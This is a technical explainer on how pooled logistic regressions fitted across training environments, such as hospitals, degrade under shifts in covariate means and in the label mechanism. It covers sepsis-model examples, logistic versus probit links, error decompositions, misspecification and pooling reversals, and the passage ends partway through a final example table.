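# Why regressions fitted on pooled training environments fail when covariate means and the label mechanism shift

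## Environments, pooled regression and the two kinds of shift

A pooled regression is a single model fitted to data from several sources without accounting for which source each case came from. Analysts pool data because more data makes the estimates less variable, and they then use the model in a new setting, such as another hospital or a later year. The data there often have a different joint distribution, which is called distribution shift, and the predictions get worse.

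The averages of the inputs and the rule that connects the inputs to the outcome commonly change together. Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024), in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, simulated both changes at once. Their training outcomes followed a logistic model, their test outcomes followed a probit model, and they drew the input averages from different ranges. A plain logistic regression did not generalize to the test data. But the weights on the inputs also changed, so the result does not show which change caused the failure.

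### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It was a penalized logistic regression, which shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It measured how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.84 in its best health system and 0.65 in its worst. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external evaluations ranged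 from 0.47 to 0.83.

Nobody has fully explained why. Wong and colleagues suspect that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, since doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. The share of encounters with sepsis also varied between hospitals, from 2.2% to 7.1%.

Each of these health systems is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use the word for a hospital, a period, a study or some intersection of these. The label Y is the outcome to predict, coded 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis. The covariates X are the recorded facts about the patient, such as age or blood pressure. The analyst has both X and Y in the training environments but has to predict Y in the test environment. In *Causal inference using invariant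 prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) grouped data into environments in the same way, but to find causes rather than to predict.

### The logistic and probit models

Both models start from an index, a weighted sum of the covariates:

η = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

The intercept α sets the baseline, and each coefficient β sets how strongly its covariate counts. A link then turns the index into a probability. The logistic model uses

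P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η)).

The probit model has a more physical reading: the label is 1 if the index plus normal noise exceeds zero. With noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that gives

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(η + ε > 0) = Φ(η),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (The logistic model has the same reading, with noise from the slightly heavier-tailed logistic distribution.) An index of 1 means a probability of 0.73 under the logistic model and 0.84 under the probit, though much of that difference is one of scale, which the coefficients can absorb.

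To fit a pooled logistic regression, the analyst finds the single α and set of βs that maximize the joint probability of all the training labels. A hospital with more patients therefore has more influence on the estimates.

An invented example, with rates far above real ones, lets readers follow the rest by hand. The only covariate is whether the patient has a weakened immune system. In every training hospital, 20% of patients have one, and 60% of them develop sepsis, compared with 10% of the other patients. With enough data, the pooled fit settles at α = −2.20 and β = 2.60. The index is then 0.40 for patients with a weakened immune system and −2.20 for the others, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, so the fit matches both sepsis rates exactly.

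### Where each change enters

A structural causal model describes how the world produces the data. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. In the example, one equation determines whether a patient has a weakened immune system. A second computes sepsis from immune status and noise. A third could compute fever from sepsis, which would make fever an effect of the label.

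When a variable's equation differs between environments, researchers call this an intervention on the variable, even if nobody intervened on purpose. An intervention on the label is therefore a change to the label's equation. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, distinguish changes to the mean of the noise, its variance and the coefficients. If the label is binary, the link can change too. In the extreme case, a sign reversal, a higher index makes label 1 less likely instead of more likely. The coefficients, intercept, link and noise together form the label mechanism.

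Such changes can be mundane. Suppose the new hospital routinely gives preventive antibiotics to patients with weakened immune systems, and their risk falls from 60% to 20%. The coefficient for a weakened immune system then falls from 2.60 to 0.81. The definition of the label can also change. Butler and colleagues point to the revision of the sepsis criteria from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. This changed which patients receive the label.

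Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor describes which patients come to the hospital, and the second describes how likely the label is for a given patient. If the new hospital is a cancer centre where 60% of patients have weakened immune systems, only the first factor changes. This is a covariate mean shift, because the mean of a yes-or-no covariate is the share of yeses. If the preventive antibiotics come into use, only the second factor changes.

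This match holds only if the covariates include all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. If an important cause is not recorded, a shift in its average changes the second factor, even though the label mechanism is the same. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails in a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there differs. The same patient produces different readings, so the relation between readings and sepsis changes even though the disease is the same.

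Two established terms are easy to confuse with these. Under covariate shift, as defined in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026), the distribution of the covariates may change but the probability of each label given the covariates does not. Under label shift, how common each label is may change, but the distribution of the covariates among cases with the same label stays the same. A covariate mean shift, by contrast, means only that the covariates' averages change, and the label mechanism may change too. A change in the label mechanism is not, in general, label shift.

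Shifts of only one kind seem to be uncommon. Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare are joint, meaning that several parts of the distribution change at once. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations to examine natural shifts in five tabular datasets, and found that changes in the distribution of the label given the covariates were the most common kind.

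### How the test error splits

Write p(x) for the model's prediction and q(x) for the true probability of label 1 in the test environment. The squared error for one case is (Y − p)². Adding and subtracting q inside the bracket gives

(Y − p)² = (Y − q)² + 2(Y − q)(q − p) + (q − p)².

Now average over test cases with the same covariates. The label Y averages to q, so the middle term vanishes. The first term becomes q(1 − q), the variance of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. Averaging over all test cases then leaves

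E[(Y − p)²] = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − p)²].

The first part is the variance of the label that no model with these covariates can remove. The second is the average squared gap between the true probability q and the prediction, and a better model could reduce only this part. Both parts are averages over the test environment's patients, so a mean shift changes which cases are averaged, while a new mechanism changes q and therefore the gap.

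*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same kind of split for every proper loss, meaning every loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Squared error (the Brier score) and log loss are both proper. For a predicted probability p, log loss equals −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Its unavoidable part is the entropy of the label, and its gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one.

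The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. For a patient who stays well, a prediction of 0.99 gives a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. If the prediction rises to 0.999, the squared error barely changes, but the log loss increases to 6.9.

Accuracy at a threshold of one half is a cruder measure. It counts predictions above 0.5 as yes and all others as no, then takes the share that are correct. If the true probability is 0.9, a model that predicts 0.6 is as accurate as one that predicts 0.9, although its squared gap is 0.09. If a shift raises the true probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and the prediction stays at 0.6, the squared gap grows from 0 to 0.09, yet accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The total squared error also falls, from 0.24 to 0.18, because the label itself becomes easier to predict. Accuracy also makes models of rare outcomes look better than they are. In the health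 system where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, a rule that never predicts sepsis is right 97.8% of the time.

Here is the invented example under all three measures. The pooled model predicts 0.10 and 0.60 throughout.

| Test hospital | Label variance | Squared gap | Squared error | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 | 84% | 0.39 |
| Mean shift only (20% → 60% weakened) | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 72% | 0.53 |
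| New mechanism only (risk 60% → 20%) | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.136 | 76% | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.132 | 0.096 | 0.228 | 48% | 0.63 |

The mean shift alone lowers performance more than the new mechanism does on every measure, even though the model's predicted probabilities under it are exactly right. Performance drops because the cancer centre has more patients whose outcome is hard to predict. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a model has gone wrong. With both changes, the gap triples from 0.032 to 0.096 because the patients the model is wrong about are now three times as common. Accuracy falls to 48%, while a rule that never predicts sepsis would score 84%.

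The share of the total rise in squared error, 0.108, assigned to each change depends on how the rise is split. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the covariates first and the outcome second, which in this example assigns 0.060 to the mean shift and 0.048 to the mechanism. Reversing the order assigns only 0.016 to the mechanism. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the two mechanisms on a blend of the covariate distributions that favours values common in both, because losses can't be compared on patients who appear in only one environment. Its formula assigns 0.029 to the mechanism.

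Their motivating example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The cause of the drop matters to them because different causes have different remedies. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment is hard to predict with the model, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If similar people have different chances of being employed in the two states, the analyst may need new labels from Maryland or additional covariates.

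### What the analyst can see of the test environment

Sometimes the analyst has no data from the target and must fix the model in advance and hope that it performs well there, a task known as domain generalization. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) contrasts this with domain adaptation, where at least some data from the target are available. Typically these are covariates without labels. For example, the new hospital has its patients' records but does not yet know who will develop sepsis. Goddard and colleagues work in this setting, as do Du and Xiang.

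Unlabelled covariates would reveal the mean shift in the example, since anyone can count the patients with weakened immune systems, but not the fall in risk from 60% to 20%. Tasche states that meaningful prediction of the test labels is not feasible without assumptions about the nature of the shift. One such assumption is that there is an invariant set, a group of covariates given which the label has the same distribution in every environment. Another is that some recorded effect of the label, such as fever, still depends on the label as it did before.

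A few labels help a good deal. Among 25 labelled patients with weakened immune systems, the observed rate of sepsis would have a standard error of 0.08 if the true risk were 20%, which is small enough to rule out 60%. Real models have many more coefficients to check. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied how many local patients are needed, using nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients on three continents. With very few local patients, the model trained elsewhere did best unchanged. With more, refitting that model on the local data worked better, and with enough of them the outside data added nothing. For five of their six core databases, the outside data was as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For a Chinese children's hospital, it was as useful as data from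 about 100 when they predicted lactate or creatinine, two standard blood values.

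## What changes when a probit replaces a logistic model

Suppose a new hospital admits the same mix of patients as the training hospitals, and the same causes raise the risk of sepsis with the same coefficients. Only the link function differs, with the training labels following a logistic model and the new labels following a probit. How much this harms predictions depends a good deal on what "the same coefficients" means, because the two models put the index on different scales.

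### How far apart the curves are

The noise added to the index has a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81, in the logistic model and 1 in the probit. Switching from logistic to probit with the same coefficients therefore cuts the noise almost in half and changes its shape slightly. With less noise, the probabilities are further from one half. The gap between the two probability curves peaks at about 0.12, near an index of 1.3.

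Dividing the probit index by a constant removes most of this gap. The usual constant is 1.702, which minimizes the largest gap. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) traces the constant's derivation to Haley in 1952. *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution* (Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2009) gives the largest remaining gap as 0.0095.

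| Index | Logistic | Probit, same coefficients | Probit, index divided by 1.702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9999997 | 0.9983 |

In the last row, the logistic and rescaled probit probabilities differ by only 0.005. But label 0 is about four times as likely under the logistic model (0.67%) as under the rescaled probit (0.17%). Without rescaling, the probit gives label 0 a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

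No single scaling constant makes the logistic and probit curves match throughout the tails. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, compares the index values at which the two curves reach the same probability. The logistic index is about 1.6 times the probit index near the centre, 1.70 times at a probability of 0.88 and 1.80 times at 0.96, and the ratio keeps growing at higher probabilities.

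### Same labels, different probabilities

The probit and logistic curves both rise with the index and equal one half when it is zero, so under either model label 1 is more probable when the index is positive and label 0 is more probable when it is negative. Dividing the index by a positive constant does not change its sign. A logistic model with the right coefficients therefore still picks the more probable label for every patient in the new hospital, and no other rule based on the same covariates can be more accurate there.

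With equal coefficients, accuracy rises. Among patients with an index of 1, the model is right for 84% instead of 73%. With the rescaled probit, accuracy can rise or fall, but by less than one percentage point. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

The predicted probabilities are not protected in this way. In the invented sepsis example, a probit with the same coefficients raises the true risk for patients with weakened immune systems from 60% to 66% and lowers it for the others from 10% to 1.4%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with weakened immune systems, the pooled model still predicts 200 cases of sepsis, but about 143 occur. The model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks no longer match the share of patients who develop sepsis. Under the rescaled probit, the true risks are 59% and 9.8%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

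Poor calibration matters for decisions that use a threshold other than one half. If the hospital runs an extra test on everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it will test 800 patients whose true risk is 1.4%.

The problem does not show up in the average log loss, which falls from 0.33 to 0.14 for those 800 patients when the probit replaces the logistic model. Of that 0.14, 0.06 is avoidable, whereas none of the 0.33 was.

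The opposite swap is riskier. Suppose the analyst has a probit model and the new labels follow a logistic model with the same coefficients. At an index of 5, the probit model gives label 0 a probability near zero, but label 0 occurs about once in 150 cases, and each occurrence has a log loss of 15. The average log loss at that index is 0.10, compared with 0.04 for a correct model.

### Fitting a logistic model to probit labels

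So far the model has been correct for its training data, but an analyst may fit a logistic model to training labels that follow a probit. With a single yes-or-no covariate, as in the sepsis example, this does no harm because the fit still matches both observed rates. With more covariate values, a logistic curve generally can't pass through all the probit probabilities, so the fit only approximates them. *Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression* (Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, 2016) describes the result as the logistic model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true model.

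That average is taken over the patients in the data, so the compromise depends on which patients they are. Suppose the true probability is Φ(x), where the single covariate x is 0 or 1 in environment A and 2 or 3 in environment B. The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logistic index that produces p. At the four values of x, the log-odds are 0, 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. A logistic regression fitted to A alone therefore has a slope of 1.67, and one fitted to B alone has a slope of 2.85, even though the label mechanism is the same in both environments.

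The model fitted to B also predicts a probability of one half at x = 0.68 instead of at zero. For a patient with x = 0.5, the true probability is 0.69, but this model predicts 0.38. Fitting with the wrong link can therefore produce wrong labels once the covariate mean shifts, whereas changing only the link at test time could not. More generally, *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) notes that the best-fitting coefficients depend on the covariate distribution unless the logistic equation holds exactly.

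### When the direction survives

With several covariates, a fit may still get the ratios between the coefficients right. These ratios are called the direction of the coefficients, and they determine how much of one covariate makes up for a given amount of another. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that with enough data a regression can recover the direction even if its link is wrong. The true link can be anything, as long as the label depends on the covariates only through one index. They need three conditions:

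- The loss is convex in the fitted index, as it is for logistic regression.
- The average loss has a proper minimum. This fails, for instance, if the covariates separate the two labels perfectly.
- The expected value of any weighted sum of the covariates, given the true index, is a linear function of that index.

The last condition is the demanding one. Normal covariates satisfy it, as do all elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses.

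Kubkowski and Mielniczuk give a short derivation that shows where linearity comes in. Let β be the true coefficients, b the fitted ones, Σ the covariance matrix of the covariates, and Λ the logistic curve. At the best fit, the model's errors are uncorrelated with every covariate. Leaving out the intercepts, this means

Cov(x, Φ(βx)) = Cov(x, Λ(bx)).

If the linearity condition holds for both the true and the fitted index, the left side equals cΣβ for some number c, and the right side equals dΣb for some number d. Both numbers are positive because both curves rise. If no covariate is an exact linear combination of the others, Σ cancels and

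b = (c/d)β.

Every slope coefficient is therefore off by the same positive factor. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk computed this factor for five probit models with independent standard normal covariates, and it ranged from 1.60 to 1.75. It was lowest when a single weak covariate kept the index near zero, and highest when three strong covariates spread the index into the tails. The theorem does not cover the intercept, so it does not guarantee that the fitted probability crosses one half in the right place.

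### Why pooling breaks the linearity condition

Take two environments of equal size with two covariates. Within each environment, the covariates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Both means are 0 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and the label depends only on x₁. Within either environment, x₁ carries no information about x₂. In the pooled data it carries a lot, because it reveals which environment a patient probably came from:

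E(x₂ | x₁) = 4 / (1 + exp(8 − 4x₁)).

The expected value of x₂ is 0.07 when x₁ is 1, 2 when x₁ is 2, and 3.93 when x₁ is 3. These values lie on an S-shaped curve, so the linearity condition fails in the pooled data, although it holds within each environment. If only one of the two means had shifted, the condition would still hold in the pooled data. Such exceptions become harder to rely on with more covariates and more environments.

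When the condition fails, the fit can give weight to a covariate that does not affect the label. In an extreme case, adapted from an example by Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, all patients within a hospital have the same covariates and only x₁ affects the label.

| Hospital | x₁ | x₂ | True probability Φ(x₁) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.67 | 0.841 | 1.67 |
| C | 2 | 3.76 | 0.977 | 3.76 |

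The log-odds equal x₂ in every training hospital, so the pooled logistic regression gives x₂ a coefficient of 1 and x₁ a coefficient of 0, and it fits the training data perfectly. In a new hospital where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3.76, it predicts a probability of 0.977, but the true probability is 0.841. Real patients vary within hospitals, and that variation would shift some of the weight back to x₁, but a pooled probit regression would have given x₂ no weight in the first place.

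Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, worked out how far the direction can be off when linearity fails. Their bound is for least squares, which fits a straight line to the labels, so it is only a rough guide for logistic regression. If θ is the angle between the true and the fitted direction, measured in a way that allows for the covariates' covariance, then

sin²θ ≤ [v² / (1 − v²)] · [(1 − R²) / R²].

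Here R² is the share of the label's variance that the regression explains. A weighted sum of the covariates can have a curved relation to the true index, and v² is the largest share of any such sum's variance that comes from the curved part. If v² is zero, the direction is exactly right. The bound is uninformative if its right-hand side is above 1.

In Duan and Li's example, two covariates are uniform over a square and one true coefficient is three times the other, which makes v² equal to 2/27. The estimated direction can be off by up to 16.4 degrees with an R² of 50%, and by up to 58.1 degrees with an R² of 10%. Low values of R² are common for yes-or-no labels; in the sepsis example it is 25%. For links that only rise, such as the probit, the error in Duan and Li's example is at most 12.5 degrees. These are worst cases, and they note that the actual bias may be much smaller. But more data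 doesn't remove it. In this example, the worst-case bias matches the ordinary estimation error at a sample size of only about 12.

### Harm to coefficients and harm to fitted effects

Researchers seem to disagree about how much a wrong link matters. Czado and Santner showed in 1992 that a wrong link can make the estimated coefficients of a binary regression biased and inefficient (more variable than necessary). In *Noncanonical Links in Generalized Linear Models*, Czado and Munk (1996) cite that work as evidence that the bias can be substantial and can also affect the estimated probabilities.

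Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. He simulated samples of 3,000 cases with two independent normal covariates, each with a true coefficient of 1, and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. He varied the shape of the noise but kept its variance fixed, so his normal noise corresponds to a rescaled probit. He recorded the average effect, which is how fast the predicted probability changes with the covariate, averaged over the sample.

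| Noise | Average coefficient | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (correct model) | 1.005 | 0.128 |
| Normal | 0.956 | 0.126 |
| Two values only | 0.835 | 0.121 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 1.028 | 0.130 |

Even the extreme two-valued noise, which lowered the coefficient by 17%, lowered the average effect by only about 5%. Cramer found the same contrast when he left out one of the two covariates, which then became part of the noise. The remaining covariate's coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.66, but its average effect stayed at 0.129.

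Stata's *probit or logit* reports a similar result from 4,000 simulated samples of 10,000 cases each. The data followed a probit model in which the true average effect of one covariate was −0.1536, and the logistic fits gave −0.1537. The agreement was slightly worse for effects calculated at the average values of the covariates, where the logistic fits gave 0.147 instead of 0.150 for a yes-or-no covariate.

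Part of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study measures. Errors in different parts of the curve can cancel in an average effect, and both sets of simulations average over the same covariate distribution used for fitting, so neither tests what happens after a mean shift. Results can also be worse when the quantity of interest depends heavily on large values. *Estimating treatment effects with a unified semi-parametric difference-in-differences approach* (2025) used a logit where a probit was correct, and the bias was mostly within 5% with at least 300 cases. When the simulated outcome was on an exponential scale, which stretches large values, the bias in the estimated effect on treated people rose to between 10% and 20%.

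The analyst also cannot rely on a test to detect the wrong link. *The Panel Information Matrix Test* (2026) fitted a logistic model to simulated probit data with repeated observations on up to 1,000 individuals, and its main tests rejected the model only about 10% to 16% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed and asymmetric links

The closeness of the logistic and probit curves does not carry over to other links. Koenker and Yoon (2006) wrote *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* partly to correct the impression that it does. They fitted probits to simulated labels with heavy-tailed noise, in samples of 500. When the noise followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the fitted probabilities were off by 0.065 on average, and the largest error in a sample averaged 0.19.

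They also modelled whether factory workers would quit within six months, using real worker characteristics and simulated quitting dates. A probit and a model with much heavier tails produced almost perfectly correlated indices but very different probabilities of quitting, so models that agree on the direction can still disagree on the risk.

Asymmetric links are a harder case because they can also change the predicted labels. One standard example is the complementary log-log model:

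P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 − exp(−exp(η)).

At an index of zero this gives 0.63, and the curve crosses one half at an index of −0.37. If the test labels follow this model with the logistic model's coefficients, every case with an index between −0.37 and 0 gets the wrong label. At −0.2, for instance, the logistic model predicts 0.45, but the true probability is 0.56. Adding 0.37 to the intercept would correct the labels, but the probabilities further out would still be wrong.

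## When a shift in covariate means harms a pooled regression

Suppose the label mechanism, including its link function, stays fixed and only the means of its causes shift. Whether this harms a pooled regression depends on which causes the analyst has recorded and whether the model has the right form. Some examples below use a numerical outcome and least squares because the arithmetic is then exact.

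### When only precision suffers

If the covariates include every cause of the label and none of its effects, and the model has the right form, the pooled fit converges on the true probabilities no matter how much the means differ. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the share of smokers differs between hospitals but the relation between smoking and lung cancer does not. The shift at the cancer centre in the invented sepsis example was also harmless. Such shifts can still mislead methods that search for invariance.

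With limited data, a mean shift does make predictions somewhat less precise. Suppose the sepsis model is fitted on 1,000 patients, 200 of them with weakened immune systems. The standard error is then 3.5 percentage points for these patients' estimated risk of 60%, and 1.1 points for the other patients' estimated risk of 10%. At the cancer centre, the less certain estimate applies to 60% of patients instead of 20%. The squared error due to estimation therefore rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0008, which is still tiny compared with the 0.18 that no model could remove.

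Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out this cost more generally. For linear regression with d independent covariates, each with variance 1, the error due to estimation is roughly proportional to

(d + sum of squared mean shifts) / n,

where n is the number of training cases. With 100 covariates, moving every mean by one standard deviation therefore only doubles the error. They found the same pattern for logistic regression when the shift is in a direction that doesn't affect the label. Such a shift changes nobody's risk, but the estimated coefficients in that direction are never exactly zero, and the shift multiplies their errors. Ge and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, no other method can beat the ordinary fit here by more than a constant factor.

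### A straight line fitted to a curve

A shift in the covariate mean can harm a regression when the model has the wrong form. Suppose the true outcome is x², with no noise, and the training covariate x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. That covariance is zero because x and −x are equally likely and have the same outcome, so the fitted line is flat at the average outcome of 1. If the mean of x moves to 3 and its variance stays at 1, the average outcome becomes 3² + 1 = 10, but the model still predicts 1.

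When the covariate has mean m and variance 1, the best-fitting line is

ŷ = 2m·x + 1 − m².

At m = 3 this line is 6x − 8. Its squared error in the test environment is 2, the same as the flat line's in training, so the two lines fit their own data equally well. But the flat line's squared error in the test environment is 119.

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states the general rule that the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the covariates if and only if the true curve is not straight. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), uses this dependence to define misspecification for regressions of any type. By that definition, the logistic fits to probit labels in the previous section are misspecified.

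Two studies can therefore use the same covariates, outcome and model, report different slopes, and both be right about their own populations. Readers can easily see that the studies cover different ranges when there is only one covariate, but Buja and colleagues warn that with several, the effect of such differences can be almost impossible to diagnose if the studies publish only separate summaries of each covariate.

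Checking the fit on the training data may not help either, because almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range. Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise with variance 1, and the training covariate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting line is 2x − 0.99, and it typically misses the curve by about 0.014. The analyst would need about 20,000 cases before the estimated curvature was likely to be two standard errors from zero. But at x = 3, the line predicts 5.01 and the true average is 9.

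If the analyst has unlabelled covariates from the test environment, reweighting can correct the fit. Each training case gets the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x),

where the two densities describe how common the value x is in each environment. The weighted fit then approaches the best line for the test environment. Ge and colleagues show that when the model's form is wrong, the ordinary fit can converge on the wrong coefficients in cases where the weighted fit converges on the best available ones.

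Weighting increases variance, and Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that a few very large weights can make the estimates much less stable. In the first x² example, the weight is exp(3x − 4.5). A case at x = 0 gets a weight of 0.01 and a case at x = 3 gets 90, but only about one training case in 740 lies above 3. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of training cases by the average squared weight. That average is about 8,100 here, so 8,100 training cases give roughly as much information as one case from the test environment. For a mean shift of 1, the average is only 2.7. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues average models fitted with different degrees of weighting. When the model's form is correct, their method puts nearly all the averaging weight on the ordinary unweighted fit.

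Sometimes the new hospital releases only summaries, such as the average age of its patients. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, study a method called entropy balancing for this situation. It chooses the most even weights that make the weighted training averages match the published ones. The weighted average of the training outcomes then estimates the average outcome in the new population. With enough data, the estimate is right if either of two conditions holds:

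- The average outcome is a linear function of the matched quantities.
- The logarithm of the density ratio w(x) is a linear function of them.

In the x² example, the log ratio, 3x − 4.5, is linear in x even though the outcome is not, so matching the mean alone gives the correct average of 10. If the test covariate also had a variance of 4, the true average would be 13, but matching only the mean would still give 10. To correct this, the hospital would also have to publish the average of x².

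### A hidden cause moves

Even a model with the right form can fail if a cause of the label is missing from the data. Goddard and colleagues illustrate this with a probit model that has two independent causes, of which the analyst uses only x₁:

Y = 1 if β₁x₁ + β₂X₂ + ε > 0.

The hidden cause X₂ is normal with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂², and the noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². For a patient with a known x₁, the only random part is β₂X₂ + ε. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so this part has mean β₂μ₂ and variance β₂²σ₂² + σ². The probability that the whole expression exceeds zero is therefore

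P(Y = 1 | x₁) = Φ( (β₁x₁ + β₂μ₂) / √(β₂²σ₂² + σ²) ).

The result is again a probit in x₁, but its intercept contains the mean of the hidden cause. With both coefficients and both variances equal to 1, it becomes Φ((x₁ + μ₂)/√2). At x₁ = 0, the probability is 0.76 when the hidden mean is +1 and 0.24 when it is −1. The label mechanism is the same in both cases, and the distribution of x₁ may be too, so it may be impossible to detect the shift from unlabelled data.

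A model trained at a hidden mean of +1 predicts label 1 for everyone with x₁ above −1. After the hidden mean moves to −1, label 1 is more probable only for people with x₁ above +1. If x₁ is standard normal, the model gives the less probable label to the 68% of people with x₁ between −1 and +1.

The variance of the hidden cause has a milder effect. It shrinks the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 0.71, much as leaving out a covariate shrank the remaining coefficient in Cramer's simulations. But this smaller coefficient is the right one for predicting from x₁ alone, and it stays right as long as the variance stays the same. Only the intercept goes wrong, so the model still ranks patients in the same order. In this example, label 1 occurs in 72% of training cases and 28% of test cases. An analyst who knew the 28% could repair the model by solving for the new intercept, provided nothing else had changed.

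The slope is also biased if the hidden cause affects the observed covariate. Suppose the hidden cause is H, with x = H + noise and Y = x + H + noise, where H and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. H tends to be higher when x is higher, so the least-squares slope is 1.5 instead of 1. If something unrelated to H raises the average of x to 3 in the test environment, the average outcome rises to 3, but the model predicts 4.5. In a similar simulation in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025), the predictions of a least-squares line fitted in one environment almost entirely missed the outcomes in another. Under that paper's model, however, the analyst can recover the true coefficients despite the hidden cause if the environments' covariate means differ in enough directions.

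### Pooling environments with different baselines

When the mean of a hidden cause differs across training environments, so does the regression intercept. These differences have little effect on the pooled slope if the intercepts are unrelated to the covariate means. If the two are related, the pooled slope is wrong even when the slope within every environment is right.

Let environment e have covariate mean m and intercept a, and let all environments share the slope β and the within-environment variance v:

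Y = a + βX + noise.

The pooled slope is the covariance of X and Y over all cases, divided by the variance of X. Since deviations of X from its environment's mean are unrelated to the intercepts, the covariance equals β·Var(X) + Cov(m, a). The variance of X is v + Var(m). Dividing one by the other gives

pooled slope = β + Cov(m, a) / (v + Var(m)).

Suppose two environments of equal size have covariate means m of −1 and +1, and a hidden cause gives them intercepts a of +3 and −3. The within-environment variance and the true slope are both 1. Then Cov(m, a) is −3, Var(m) is 1, and the pooled slope is 1 − 3/(1 + 1) = −0.5. The pooled model predicts a lower outcome for a higher x, even though a higher x raises the outcome in both environments. A larger within-environment variance would reduce this bias. With a variance of 8, the pooled slope would be 0.67.

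The same formula can also be written as an average of the slope within groups and the slope between group means, weighted by how much of the covariate's variance lies within and between groups. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (Hait, 2026) presents this as a standard result, citing work by Mundlak from 1978. In the example, the average outcomes of the two environments are +2 and −2, so the slope between them is −2. Half of the covariate's variance lies within environments and half between them, so the pooled slope is the average of the within-environment slope of 1 and the between-environment slope of −2, which is −0.5. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates the same relation with ellipses drawn around five groups.

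With noise of variance 1, the pooled line has a squared error of 5.5 on the training data, while a line with the true slope and the average intercept has an error of 10. The pooled line is the better predictor for a random case from the training environments because x carries information about which environment the case came from, and hence about the hidden cause. In a test environment where x averages 2 and the hidden cause averages 0, the pooled line's error rises to 12.25, but the line with the true slope has an error of 1.

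The same reversal can happen with yes-or-no labels. In this invented example, both hospitals have 1,000 patients, but patients tend to reach hospital A later, when an infection is more advanced.

| Hospital | Share with weakened immune systems | Sepsis, weakened | Sepsis, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Pooled | 50% | 24% | 37% |

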